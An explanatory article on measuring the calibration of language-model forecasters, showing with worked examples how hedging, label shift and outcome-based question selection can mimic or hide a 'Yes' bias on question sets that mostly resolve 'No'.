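# Calibration of large language model forecasters: telling a "Yes" bias from an imbalance of "No" outcomes

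## What calibration measures and what a "Yes" bias is

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as its probabilities imply. For example, rain should fall on about 70% of the days to which it gives a 70% chance of rain. Weather services and medical statisticians have checked forecasts this way for decades. Researchers now apply the same checks to large language models because people ask these models for probabilities on elections, prices, wars and company announcements. Several studies report that the models lean towards "Yes", giving too much probability to whatever event the question names. However, most such questions end in "No", and on a set like that, a forecaster that merely hedges by keeping its probabilities close to 50% will also be too high on average, so a high average alone does not show a "Yes" bias.

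### Binary questions and the bots that answer them

A binary question resolves as "Yes" or "No" once its outcome is settled under criteria written in advance. In an early 2026 tournament for AI forecasters, the forecasting platform Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file papers for a stock-market listing before March 15, and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1. The Anthropic question resolved "Yes". Some questions never resolve cleanly, and Metaculus annulled 30 of the tournament's 327. The share of questions in a set that resolved "Yes" is the set's base rate, which was 33% for the tournament's binary questions. A base rate far from 50% is called a class imbalance, and on forecasting platforms it usually means many more "No" outcomes than "Yes" outcomes.

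A bot is a program that submits forecasts made by one or more language models. Metaculus runs its own bots as a baseline for the competitors. They start by searching the internet for news on the question, then put the question, its background, the resolution criteria, a summary of the news and the day's date into a prompt of about thirty lines. The prompt describes the model as a professional forecaster at a job interview. Before giving a number, the model has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in "No" and one that ends in "Yes". The prompt also includes a reminder that the world mostly changes slowly, so the status quo deserves extra weight. The model ends its answer with a percentage. Each bot runs the prompt five times and submits an aggregate of the five answers. Competitors use more elaborate versions of this process.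 According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, prize winners in the autumn 2025 tournament made about 28 model calls per question, usually spread over research, forecasting, critique and aggregation, while the other entrants made about 7.

The best of these bots now forecast about as well as the best people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten top bots finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of ten Pro forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their excellent forecasting records. The gap is indistinguishable from luck (two-sided p = 0.935). On a question that resolves "Yes", the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the Pros' probability. A deficit of 0.26 therefore means that the bots typically gave the eventual outcome about a quarter of a percent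 less probability, in relative terms, than the Pros did. In the second quarter of 2025 the deficit was 20.03 points, or about 18%. In the summer 2026 results, four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the Pro team by 12.08 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on a separate benchmark, which compares models with superforecasters, people with top records in earlier contests. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' services, objects that sports databases or climate records can settle some of the benchmark's supposedly harder questions, and that the leading systems may be repackaging market prices. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models trail the specialised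 systems by about six months.

### Building a calibration plot

Forecasts this accurate can still be biased in one direction. The usual way to check is with a calibration plot, also called a reliability diagram. For a hypothetical bot that answered 100 binary questions using only five different probabilities, we would sort the questions into bins by forecast, then calculate the fraction of questions in each bin that resolved "Yes".

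| Forecast | Questions | Resolved "Yes" | Share "Yes" | Share minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 2 | 5% | −5 points |
| 30% | 25 | 5 | 20% | −10 points |
| 50% | 15 | 6 | 40% | −10 points |
| 70% | 10 | 6 | 60% | −10 points |
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 80% | −10 points |

Each bin then becomes one point on a plot, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of "Yes" outcomes on the vertical axis. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal from (0%, 0%) to (100%, 100%). All five of this bot's points lie below it.

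Real forecasts seldom take only five values, so the analyst has to choose where to divide the bins, and that choice can change the plot. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got three drastically different pictures. Their method starts by giving each distinct forecast value its own bin, in ascending order. It then merges any bin that has a higher share of events than its neighbour on the right, and repeats this until the shares never fall from left to right. The analyst doesn't have to pick a number of bins, so two analysts with the same data get the same plot. The method assumes that higher forecasts never go with rarer events, which seems a mild assumption for any forecaster worth studying.

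### What each fault looks like

An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities closer to 0% and 100% than outcomes warrant. For example, 15% of the events it puts at 5% might happen, and 85% of those it puts at 95%. On a calibration plot, its points lie above the diagonal at low forecasts and below it at high ones, so a line through them is flatter than the diagonal.

Underconfidence, or hedging, means giving forecasts that are too close to 50%. For example, events forecast at 30% might happen 15% of the time, and events forecast at 70% might happen 85% of the time. The points on the plot then fall below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right, which is the reverse of the pattern for overconfidence.

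A "Yes" bias makes forecasts too high at every level, including the middle, so the whole curve lies below the diagonal, as the invented bot's does. The term covers only the excess that remains after accounting for overconfidence and underconfidence. This qualification is needed because hedging also puts points below the diagonal on the left half of the plot, where most of a competent forecaster's answers fall when most questions resolve "No".

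For the same reason, a single bin is poor evidence for any of these labels. Suppose a bot gave 20% to each of a batch of events and only 10% of them happened. That fits underconfidence as defined here, where confidence means distance from 50%, because the bot gave each event an 80% chance of not happening and 90% of them didn't happen. Some readers might use "overconfident" differently and apply it to this bot because it was too ready to believe the events would happen. The bin fits a "Yes" bias just as well as it fits underconfidence. Similarly, either overconfidence or a "Yes" bias could produce a bin at 80% in which 70% of the events happened.

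Telling a "Yes" bias from hedging requires both halves of the calibration plot. A rough test, usable even on small samples, pools all forecasts under 50% into one point and all forecasts over 50% into another. Two points below the diagonal suggest a "Yes" bias, while a left point below it and a right point above it suggest hedging. Mixtures of the two are common and hard to read from a plot, which is one reason to measure each fault numerically.

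### The mean gap and logistic recalibration

The simplest measure is the mean gap, which is the average forecast minus the base rate. The invented bot's forecasts average 35%, and 27 of its 100 questions resolved "Yes", so its mean gap is +8 points. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe four levels of calibration for medical risk models. The least demanding is agreement between the average forecast and the base rate. They regard the most demanding level, which requires correct probabilities for every possible combination of a patient's characteristics, as utopian.

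The mean gap cannot distinguish a "Yes" bias from hedging on an imbalanced set. A second bot might forecast 25% for events whose true chance is 10%, and 75% for events whose true chance is 90%. It hedges symmetrically, because both forecasts are 15 points too close to 50%. If a question set has eight unlikely events for every two likely ones, this bot's forecasts average 35% against an expected base rate of 26%. Its mean gap is +9 points, slightly larger than that of the bot with a "Yes" bias.

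Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, separates the two. It works in log-odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 2.2 and 10% becomes about −2.2. The analyst then fits this equation to all the forecasts and outcomes at once, without any bins:

log-odds of "Yes" = a + b × (log-odds of the forecast)

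*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) applies the same equation to prediction markets, where traders' prices serve as probabilities. The fitting method, maximum likelihood, finds the values of a and b that make the observed outcomes most probable. A calibrated forecaster has a = 0 and b = 1.

The slope b measures spread. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts are overconfident and should move towards 50%, and a slope above 1 means that they are underconfident and should move away from it. The intercept a measures direction. At a forecast of 50%, the log-odds of the forecast are zero, so a alone determines how often such events happen. A negative a means that they happen less than half the time, which is a "Yes" bias. For the bot in the table, the fit gives a of about −0.55 and b of about 1.0, so events it forecasts at 50% happen roughly 37% of the time. The hedging bot has almost the same mean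 gap, but its a = 0 and b = 2 indicate underconfidence without a "Yes" bias. The fitted equation can also be used to correct new forecasts, and Metaculus has tried this on real bots.

The slope and the intercept measure different faults, as reversing every question shows. If each question asks about not-X instead of X, and the forecaster answers coherently, the log-odds of both the forecast and the outcome change sign. The slope stays the same, but the intercept changes from negative to positive. Overconfidence therefore doesn't depend on which way the questions are asked, whereas the direction of a "Yes" bias depends on which outcome is labelled "Yes".

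Published intercepts need careful reading because analysts fit them in different ways. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* fits a and b together and takes a negative intercept as a sign of overall overprediction. That reading is safe only when b is close to 1. With a = −0.3 and b = 0.5, for example, events forecast at 5% happen between 14% and 15% of the time, so a set of such forecasts shows clear underprediction despite the negative intercept. Other analysts hold b at 1 and fit only the intercept. Their intercept is zero exactly when the mean gap is zero and, like the mean gap, does not detect hedging. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* keeps both a and b in its tables, on the ground that the slope is easiest to interpret when the intercept is not the main influence on the result.

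The fit also needs forecasts on both sides of 50%. If a bot always forecasts 10% and 5% of the events happen, then a = −0.75 with b = 1 fits perfectly, and so does a = 0 with b = 1.34. The first solution is a pure "Yes" bias and the second is pure underconfidence, and more data of this kind would not help distinguish them. If a bot always forecasts 50% and the base rate is 20%, the intercept is −1.39 and the slope is undefined. The intercept then reflects only the base rate, so we can't use the equation to decide whether to call the bot biased or merely ignorant.

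Van Calster and colleagues point out that an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee that the curve lies near the diagonal, because deviations above and below it can cancel out. They cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise curve, and consider it defensible to report only the intercept and slope for small samples. A question set with a base rate of 20% would need 1,000 resolved questions to yield 200 "Yes" outcomes.

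### The Brier score and its parts

Calibration is only part of what makes a forecast useful. A bot that answered 27% to every question in the table's set would have a mean gap of zero and a single point exactly on the diagonal, but it would be useless for telling which questions were more likely to resolve "Yes". It would lack discrimination, which is the difference between a forecaster's average probability on questions that resolve "Yes" and its average on those that resolve "No". For the bot in the table, these averages are about 60% and 26%.

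The Brier score rewards calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0, and lower is better. Metaculus gives three reference points: perfect foresight scores 0, answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average. The score splits into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

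Reliability is a penalty, equal to the squared distance between each bin's forecast and its share of "Yes", averaged over all questions. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's share of "Yes" and the overall base rate, and it grows as the forecaster gets better at separating likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the base rate times (1 minus the base rate), and the forecaster cannot change it. The invented bot's score of 0.142 is 0.007 for reliability, minus 0.062 for resolution, plus 0.197 for uncertainty. The split is exact when forecasts take only a few distinct values, as they do here. Sorting continuous forecasts into bins leaves a remainder, which the merging procedure of Dimitriadis and colleagues avoids.

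Brier scores from question sets with different base rates are not comparable, which matters when looking for a "Yes" bias. Uncertainty is 0.25 when half the questions resolve "Yes" and 0.16 when a fifth do, so a forecaster that knows only the base rate scores 0.09 better on the second set. Other differences in difficulty also make scores incomparable. Metaculus notes that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects to score worse than 0.207 on any question whose probability is between about 30% and 70%.

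The other is that a small bias adds little to the score. Errors are squared, so a bias of 10 percentage points at every level adds only 0.01. The invented bot's bias is obvious in the table but accounts for only 0.007 of its score of 0.142. A bot can therefore score about as well as the Pros despite a noticeable bias towards "Yes". Larger errors worsen the score much more, as the rain forecasts for Niamey show. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the ensemble system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a world leader, scored 0.266 there. This was worse than the 0.244 it would have scored by forecasting the season's average frequency of rain every day. The system's ability to tell wet days from dry ones improved its score by 0.044, but miscalibration worsened it by 0.066.

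### How much scatter chance produces

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's plot does not lie exactly on the diagonal when it is made from a finite set of questions. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced a way to draw the scatter that luck alone would produce. The method assumes that the forecasts are calibrated. For each question, a computer draws a new outcome, "Yes" with a probability equal to the forecast and "No" otherwise. It then computes the plot, the mean gap or the Brier score from these simulated outcomes, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results form a band around the diagonal. If the real result falls outside the band, either the forecaster is miscalibrated or the outcomes were unusual. Dimitriadis and colleagues call this a consistency band, as distinct from a confidence band, which surrounds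 the estimated curve and shows how uncertain it is.

No single bin in the bot's table is surprising on its own. A calibrated forecaster would see 6 or fewer of its 15 questions at 50% resolve "Yes" about 30% of the time, and the shortfalls in the other bins are about as ordinary. The combined shortfall is more unusual. Calibrated forecasts would yield 35 "Yes" outcomes on average, give or take about 4, and would yield 27 or fewer only about 3% of the time. The logistic fit gives a similar result, with a 95% interval for a that runs from about −1.1 to just below zero. A hundred questions are barely enough to detect a bias of nearly 10 points, and only when the bins are pooled.

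Metaculus ran a simulation of this kind on real data in response to a claim that its users' forecasts about AI were close to chance. It used 64 resolved binary questions on AI and the Community Prediction, a time-weighted median of users' forecasts, which had scored 0.207 on those questions. In each run, every question resolved "Yes" independently with a probability equal to its average Community Prediction, as it would if the crowd were perfectly calibrated. The simulated score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs. The analysts also drew a 50% interval around each point of the calibration plot, and about half of the intervals crossed the diagonal, roughly as expected for calibrated forecasts.

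Metaculus says explicitly that the result does not show the crowd to be perfectly calibrated. With forecasts that score around 0.2, chance routinely moves the share of "Yes" outcomes among 64 questions by 5 or 6 points in either direction, so a mean gap of 8 points, the size of the invented bot's, could easily go unnoticed. A band around the diagonal also tests for every kind of miscalibration, so a bot that only hedges can fall outside it. To test for a "Yes" bias in particular, one can refit the logistic equation with *a* held at zero, draw simulated outcomes from the adjusted probabilities, and check whether the real plot still lies too low.

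All of these simulations treat the questions as independent, and Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail. The outcomes of forecasting questions often share a cause. One unexpected model release can make several questions about AI resolve "Yes" in the same week, and a quiet month can make a whole batch resolve "No". Metaculus gives some questions in its bot tournaments less weight for this reason. When questions are linked like this, the true scatter is wider than the simulated band, so a plot just outside the band is weaker evidence of bias than it would be if the questions were independent.

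## A simulated forecaster without "Yes" bias on questions that mostly resolve "No"

An imbalance of "No" outcomes does not by itself raise a forecaster's average above the base rate. If 20% of questions resolve "Yes", a calibrated forecaster's probabilities average 20%, so its mean gap is zero. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 100 questions that each ask whether a particular cardinal will become pope, so only one can resolve "Yes". A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% averages 1%. A better-informed forecaster who gives 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to each of the other 95 also averages about 1%. Neither forecaster leans towards "Yes", although 99% of the questions resolve "No".

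A mean gap on such a set must therefore have another cause besides the imbalance, and a "Yes" bias is only one possibility. The examples below use invented forecasters and expected counts, so they leave out chance variation.

### Hedging

In a set of 100 questions, 80 have a 10% chance of resolving "Yes" and 20 have a 60% chance. On average, 8 + 12 = 20 of them resolve "Yes", so the base rate is 20%. A simulated forecaster can tell the two groups apart but is underconfident. It halves the log-odds of every true chance, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3, so it forecasts 25% when the true chance is 10%. Odds of 1.5 become about 1.22, so it forecasts 55% when the true chance is 60%. Its average forecast is 31%, which is 11 points above the base rate.

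The forecaster treats "Yes" and "No" exactly alike. Its average is too high because most of the questions have a true chance far below 50%, and hedging raises those forecasts much more than it lowers the few above 50%. Logistic recalibration identifies this fault correctly, giving a = 0 and b = 2, because the true log-odds are always twice the forecast's. Reversing every question gives 80 questions with a true chance of 90% and 20 with a true chance of 40%. The forecaster then gives 75% and 45%, for an average of 69% against a base rate of 80%. The same hedging now looks like an 11-point lean towards "No" instead of an 11-point lean towards "Yes".

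Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, hold the slope at 1 when they fit the intercept. Events that the hedging forecaster puts at 50% would happen half the time, but its intercept fitted this way is −0.63, which misleadingly suggests that they happen about 35% of the time.

Stretching the log-odds away from 50% corrects this kind of hedging. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) shows that the usual formula for this is the same as Platt scaling with no shift term, or a = 0 in the notation used here. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) assumes that language models tend to hedge towards 50%, and multiplies the log-odds of an ensemble's forecasts by √3, or about 1.73. This made the ensemble's Brier score slightly worse, raising it from 0.152 to 0.154, whereas the same stretch would have improved the simulated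 forecaster's score from 0.138 to 0.121. So either the ensemble had little hedging left to correct, or its hedging was not centred on 50%.

The second possibility matters because people and models may hedge towards a starting point other than 50%. *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs* (Peker and Wilkening, 2022) studies crowds whose members share a prior, meaning a probability they held before receiving any private information. If the prior is 70% and the crowd's average forecast is 60%, the private information lowered the average. Stretching the forecast away from 50% would wrongly raise it, so Peker and Wilkening stretch it away from an estimate of the prior instead.

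Suppose the timid forecaster halves its distance from 20%, measured in log-odds, instead of its distance from 50%. Its forecasts are then 14% and 38%, and they average 19%. The mean gap almost disappears and the slope is still 2, but the jointly fitted intercept is now +1.39, which would look like a strong lean towards "No" if read alone. In general, a forecaster that hedges towards some probability has an intercept equal to (1 − b) times the log-odds of that probability. When b is far from 1, it therefore helps to compute a/(1 − b), the log-odds at which the fitted curve crosses the diagonal. The curve crosses at 50% for the first version of the forecaster and at 20% for the second. A hedging forecaster whose curve crossed at 70% would have a real lean towards "Yes".

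### Counting wrong calls

A cruder check is to convert each forecast to "Yes" or "No" and count the mistakes. Suppose a forecaster answers 20 questions that resolve "Yes" and 80 that resolve "No", and gets 20% of each group wrong.

| | Resolved "Yes" | Resolved "No" | Wrong calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called "Yes" | 16 | 16 | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Called "No" | 4 | 64 | 4 of 68 (6%) |

The simulated forecaster is equally good at recognising both outcomes. On a set with 50 of each, 10 of its 50 "Yes" calls and 10 of its 50 "No" calls would be wrong. On the imbalanced set, its errors can look like a "Yes" bias, because it calls "Yes" 32 times when only 20 events happen. Half of those "Yes" calls are wrong, compared with about one in seventeen of its "No" calls. Its overall accuracy on this set is 80%, the same as that of a forecaster that always said "No".

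Comparing error rates by outcome can also make a calibrated forecaster look biased towards "No". Van den Goorbergh and colleagues built models to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, using records of 3,369 women, of whom 20% had a malignancy. One model had a calibration intercept of 0.06 and a slope of 0.99 on patients held back for testing, so its probabilities were about right. With a cut-off of 50%, however, it correctly classified only 31% of the malignant tumours, compared with 96% of the benign ones, which would suggest a heavy bias towards "benign". When most outcomes are "No" and the evidence is imperfect, a calibrated forecaster gives few cases a probability above 50%, so it misses many of the events that do happen.

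Judging whether a forecaster is biased therefore requires the probabilities behind its calls. It can't be called neutral just because its error rates are equal, or biased just because its shares of wrong calls are unequal. If the forecaster in the table gave "Yes" a probability of 50% on each "Yes" call and 6% on each "No" call, it was calibrated. If it gave 80% and 20%, its probabilities were far too high.

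### Expecting a different mix of outcomes

A forecaster that gives only forecasts of 80% and 20% would be perfectly calibrated on a set with 50 "Yes" and 50 "No" outcomes if 40 of the 50 questions it put at 80% resolved "Yes", along with 10 of the 50 it put at 20%. On the set with 20 "Yes" outcomes, its forecasts average 39%, so the mean gap is 19 points. It uses the evidence as well as before, but its forecasts are still calibrated for a set in which half of the questions resolve "Yes".

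Statisticians call this change label shift or prior shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, define it as a change in how common each outcome is, while the evidence that goes with each outcome stays the same. Bayes' rule then gives the correction. For a forecast p that was calibrated on the old set:

corrected probability = w(Yes) × p / [w(Yes) × p + w(No) × (1 − p)]

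Each weight w is the outcome's share in the new set divided by its share in the old one. If the share of "Yes" falls from 50% to 20%, w(Yes) is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and w(No) is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A forecast of 80% then becomes (0.8 × 0.4)/(0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.6), or 50%. Multiplying the odds of "Yes" by 0.4/1.6 = 0.25 is a simpler way to get the same result.

| Forecast calibrated for 50% "Yes" | Correct forecast for 20% "Yes" |
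|---|---|
| 95% | 83% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 10% | 3% |

Dividing all odds by four subtracts 1.39 from every log-odds, so the fit is a = −1.39 and b = 1, the pattern that defines a "Yes" bias. No statistic computed from this one set of forecasts and outcomes can show whether a forecaster favours "Yes" because it expects the wrong mix of "Yes" and "No" outcomes or for some other reason.

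Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrate the effect in the other direction. They simulate points from two overlapping clusters, one for each outcome, and give each point the exact probability of one outcome for a population split evenly between the two. They then draw new points from a population in which that outcome makes up 80%. Among new points with probabilities between 40% and 60%, far more than half have that outcome, whereas about half would if the probabilities were still calibrated. This agrees with the formula, which changes a forecast of 50% to 80%.

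The tumour models give a check on real data. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also trained versions on data artificially balanced between malignant and benign cases, a common practice in machine learning. Tested on patients with the natural mix, these versions had intercepts between −1.32 and −1.50, close to the −1.39 that the formula gives when the share of malignant cases drops from 50% to 20%. They were no better than the models trained without balancing at telling malignant tumours from benign ones. In simulations where 1%, 10% and 30% of cases had the event, the median intercepts after balancing were at or below −4.5, −2.1 and −0.7, while the formula gives −4.60, −2.20 and −0.85. Refitting the intercept alone brought the medians back to nearly zero. However, a later review, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), cites simulations with other algorithms in which recalibration could not always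 correct the miscalibration.

The correction is valid only if the evidence that goes with each outcome is unchanged, and a lower base rate does not guarantee that. For example, using the earlier questions with true chances of 10% and 60%, a set with 20 of the first kind and 80 of the second has a base rate of 50%, while a set with 80 and 20 has a base rate of 20%. A forecaster that says 10% and 60% is calibrated on both sets, and dividing its odds by four on the second would make its forecasts too low. Podkopaev and Ramdas call this covariate shift, because the mix of questions changes while the chance of "Yes" for each kind stays the same. Real changes in a question set are probably a mixture of covariate shift and the change that the correction assumes. A good forecaster needs no adjustment if a platform adds many questions about events that are clearly remote from the text, but it does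 need one if the added questions look just like the old ones and resolve "No" more often.

A medical example in Van Calster and colleagues shows that the calibration intercept can have the opposite sign from the one the simple formula predicts. Researchers developed a model to predict blocked coronary arteries at centres where 31% of patients had the condition, then tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% did. Label shift alone would have made the forecasts too low, with an intercept of about +0.56. The actual intercept was −1.04 and the slope was 0.63, so the forecasts were too high and too extreme. Other differences between the patients, or faults in the model, must have outweighed the change in base rate.

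### Whether the wrong mix is the forecaster's fault

One view is that a forecaster that ignores the mix of "Yes" and "No" outcomes has made an ordinary forecasting error, because forecasters are supposed to judge how often things of a given kind happen, and anyone can look up how a platform's earlier questions resolved. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) treats the mix as something to learn. It recalibrates forecasts on ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws its questions from nine sources, using one slope and intercept for all sources plus a separate offset for each. A penalty keeps the offsets small unless the data support larger ones. The method can lower forecasts on a source where "No" is common without lowering them elsewhere. Its historical results may be optimistic, since forecasts on the same question at other dates could remain in the training data.

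A forecaster may be able to infer the share of questions that will resolve "Yes" before any of them resolve. Suppose its past record shows that it calls "Yes" on 80% of the events that happen and 20% of those that don't. On a new set of questions, it calls "Yes" 32% of the time. If a fraction q of the questions will resolve "Yes", then 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.32, so q = 20%. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a method of this kind to estimate their weights, and in their simulation it worked almost as well as knowing the true weights. The method relies on the same assumption of unchanged evidence. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first.

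The opposing view is that the mix of "Yes" and "No" outcomes is a property of the question set, and that matching it is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Van Calster and colleagues list differences in disease rates between hospitals among the causes of miscalibration unrelated to how the algorithm was developed. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) note that a model can score well on a mostly "No" set by giving everything a low probability. They suspected that PaLM 2, an early Google model, had done so. Paleka and colleagues worry more generally that systems may benefit from quirks of a benchmark that are absent from real questions. They found that even weak classifiers could exceed 80% accuracy on one set of binary questions generated from news articles.

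Both sides would accept that a user who takes the 80% at face value is misled. They disagree about whether the error comes from expecting the wrong mix of outcomes or from a bias toward "Yes" itself, which can be tested. An error that comes from expecting the wrong mix should shrink when the forecaster learns the base rate, and should disappear on a set where about half of the questions naturally resolve "Yes". A bias toward "Yes" itself should survive both changes, and should also show up when someone asks the same question in reverse. It seems fair to excuse the error when a forecaster first encounters an unfamiliar set, but much less so on a platform with hundreds of resolved questions that the forecaster could have looked up.

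### Balancing the set by dropping "No" questions

Dropping "No" questions at random until as many "No" as "Yes" questions remain makes the problem worse, because it selects questions by their outcome, which no forecaster could have known in advance.

If a calibrated forecaster gives 20% to each of 100 questions and 20 resolve "Yes", dropping 60 of the 80 "No" questions leaves 40, half of which resolved "Yes". The forecasts then appear 30 points too low. Forecasts at other probabilities also appear too low. In the set with true chances of 10% and 60%, keeping a quarter of the "No" questions leaves 26 forecasts at 10%, of which 31% resolved "Yes", and 14 at 60%, of which 86% did. The average forecast is 27.5%, but the new base rate is 50%. Dropping three-quarters of the "No" questions multiplies all the odds of "Yes" by four, so the fit gives a = +1.39 and b = 1, which indicates a pure bias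 towards "No" even though the forecaster is unbiased. The forecaster that wrongly expected half of the questions to resolve "Yes" now looks perfectly calibrated.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) analyses the general problem, which arises whenever people judge forecasters only after a disaster. One simulation compares a forecaster that makes the best possible use of its information with an "extremist" that adds a constant 2.5 to the same forecasts. Across all 10,000 cases, the mean squared error is 0.67 for the first forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. Grouping cases by forecast avoids the problem, because a calibrated forecaster's events should happen at the stated rate within each group. Groups defined by outcome have no such benchmark. *Preventing the Forecaster's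 Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) likewise argues that separating forecasts by outcome is enough to bias an evaluation. It adds that forecasters who expect scrutiny only after extreme events have an incentive to exaggerate the probability of those events.

Scoring can cause the same problem, even if nobody drops a question. Pratt and colleagues compared PaLM 2 with an internal prediction market at Google on 78 events. With a simple prompt, the model had a better Brier score than the market, 0.122 against 0.133. The researchers then computed a weighted score, which gives equal weight to the Brier scores for "Yes" and "No" events. On this score the market did better, with 0.175 against 0.196 for the model. The researchers concluded that the model's apparent success probably came from a tendency to predict low probabilities.

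The weighted score cannot support that conclusion alone, because forecasts that are too high can improve it. On a set with a 20% base rate, answering 20% every time scores 0.64 on the "Yes" questions and 0.04 on the "No" questions, for a weighted score of 0.34. Answering 50% every time gives a lower, and so better, weighted score of 0.25, even though 50% is too high. In Pratt and colleagues' data, the scores for the two kinds of event imply that about a quarter of the events happened. The model's forecasts averaged 25%, close to that base rate, while the market's averaged 33%, which was too high. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues criticise an earlier study of imbalanced data for a similar mistake, because a lower Brier score on the rarer outcome showed only that the probabilities predicted for that outcome had moved closer to 1.

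Pratt and colleagues were right that a forecaster can get a good Brier score on a mostly "No" set without much skill. Discrimination is a more direct measure of skill, and dropping "No" questions at random changes it only by chance. Balancing the set by outcome is therefore acceptable for measuring discrimination, but not calibration.

The same caution applies to benchmarks that are balanced from the start. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, given results from related experiments. One example is the hypothesis that a particular drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. The source data were imbalanced, so the team chose hypotheses such that exactly half were true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked true hypotheses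 above false ones fairly well, but their probabilities were too low, and their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. The team calls this underconfidence, which in the terms used here is a lean towards "No".

Most such hypotheses are probably false in nature. If so, the probabilities from a model calibrated for the natural mix would look too low on this benchmark, for the same reason as those of the calibrated forecaster above. Telling the models to start from a prior of 50% improved their calibration only modestly and hurt their discrimination. So the mix the models expect may be part of the explanation, but either there are other causes or the models could not use the instruction properly. Igoe and colleagues also trained a model on two fields of biology and tested it on a third. Its calibration carried over but its discrimination did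 not, and they suggest this may be because every field was deliberately balanced. Apparently a model can learn a benchmark's mix without learning to tell which hypotheses are true.

An analyst can balance a question set without looking at outcomes, for example by reversing the wording of a randomly chosen half of the questions. The first hedging forecaster would then be 11 points too high on one half and 11 points too low on the other, for a mean gap of zero.

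### What the mean gap, intercept and slope report

The forecasters above produce the following results. The last column holds the slope at 1, as van den Goorbergh and colleagues do.

| Forecaster | Mean gap | a | b | a with b held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hedges towards 50% | +11 points | 0 | 2 | −0.63 |
| Hedges towards 50%, all questions reversed | −11 points | 0 | 2 | +0.63 |
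| Hedges towards 20% | −1 point | +1.39 | 2 | +0.07 |
| Expects 50% "Yes" | +19 points | −1.39 | 1 | −1.39 |
| Calibrated, "No" questions dropped | −22.5 points | +1.39 | 1 | +1.39 |

The mean gap and the intercept in the last column measure the overall direction of the error on a particular set of questions, whatever its cause. The slope measures only spread, and it equals 1 in the last two rows even though the forecasts there miss by about 20 points on average. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, warn that the slope does not necessarily measure calibration, and found that 30 of 40 recent papers using it had explicitly interpreted it as doing so. The jointly fitted intercept comes closest to measuring a "Yes" bias, but an analyst has to read it together with the slope and know how the questions were chosen.

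The jointly fitted intercept describes how often events forecast at 50% happen, so it is more precise when there are plenty of forecasts on both sides of 50%. An imbalanced set has few high forecasts. With a base rate of 20%, a calibrated forecaster can give 50% or more to at most 40 questions in 100, because those 100 questions have 20 expected "Yes" outcomes and each such forecast accounts for at least half of one. The hedging forecaster goes above 50% on only 20. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* derives the uncertainty of such fits from the information in each forecast. Applied to the hedging forecaster's 100 questions, this method gives a 95% range of about 1.1 to 2.9 for the slope and −0.76 to +0.76 for the intercept. Events forecast at 50% might then happen between 32% and 68% of the time. With 1,000 questions of the same kind, the range narrows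 to between 44% and 56%.

The same shortage affects the rough test that pools forecasts above and below 50%. The hedging forecaster's upper point should lie above the diagonal, because 60% of the events it puts at 55% happen. But in about a quarter of samples, 10 or fewer of those 20 questions resolve "Yes", and the point falls below the diagonal. The lower point is almost certainly below it too, so the test would wrongly indicate a "Yes" bias.

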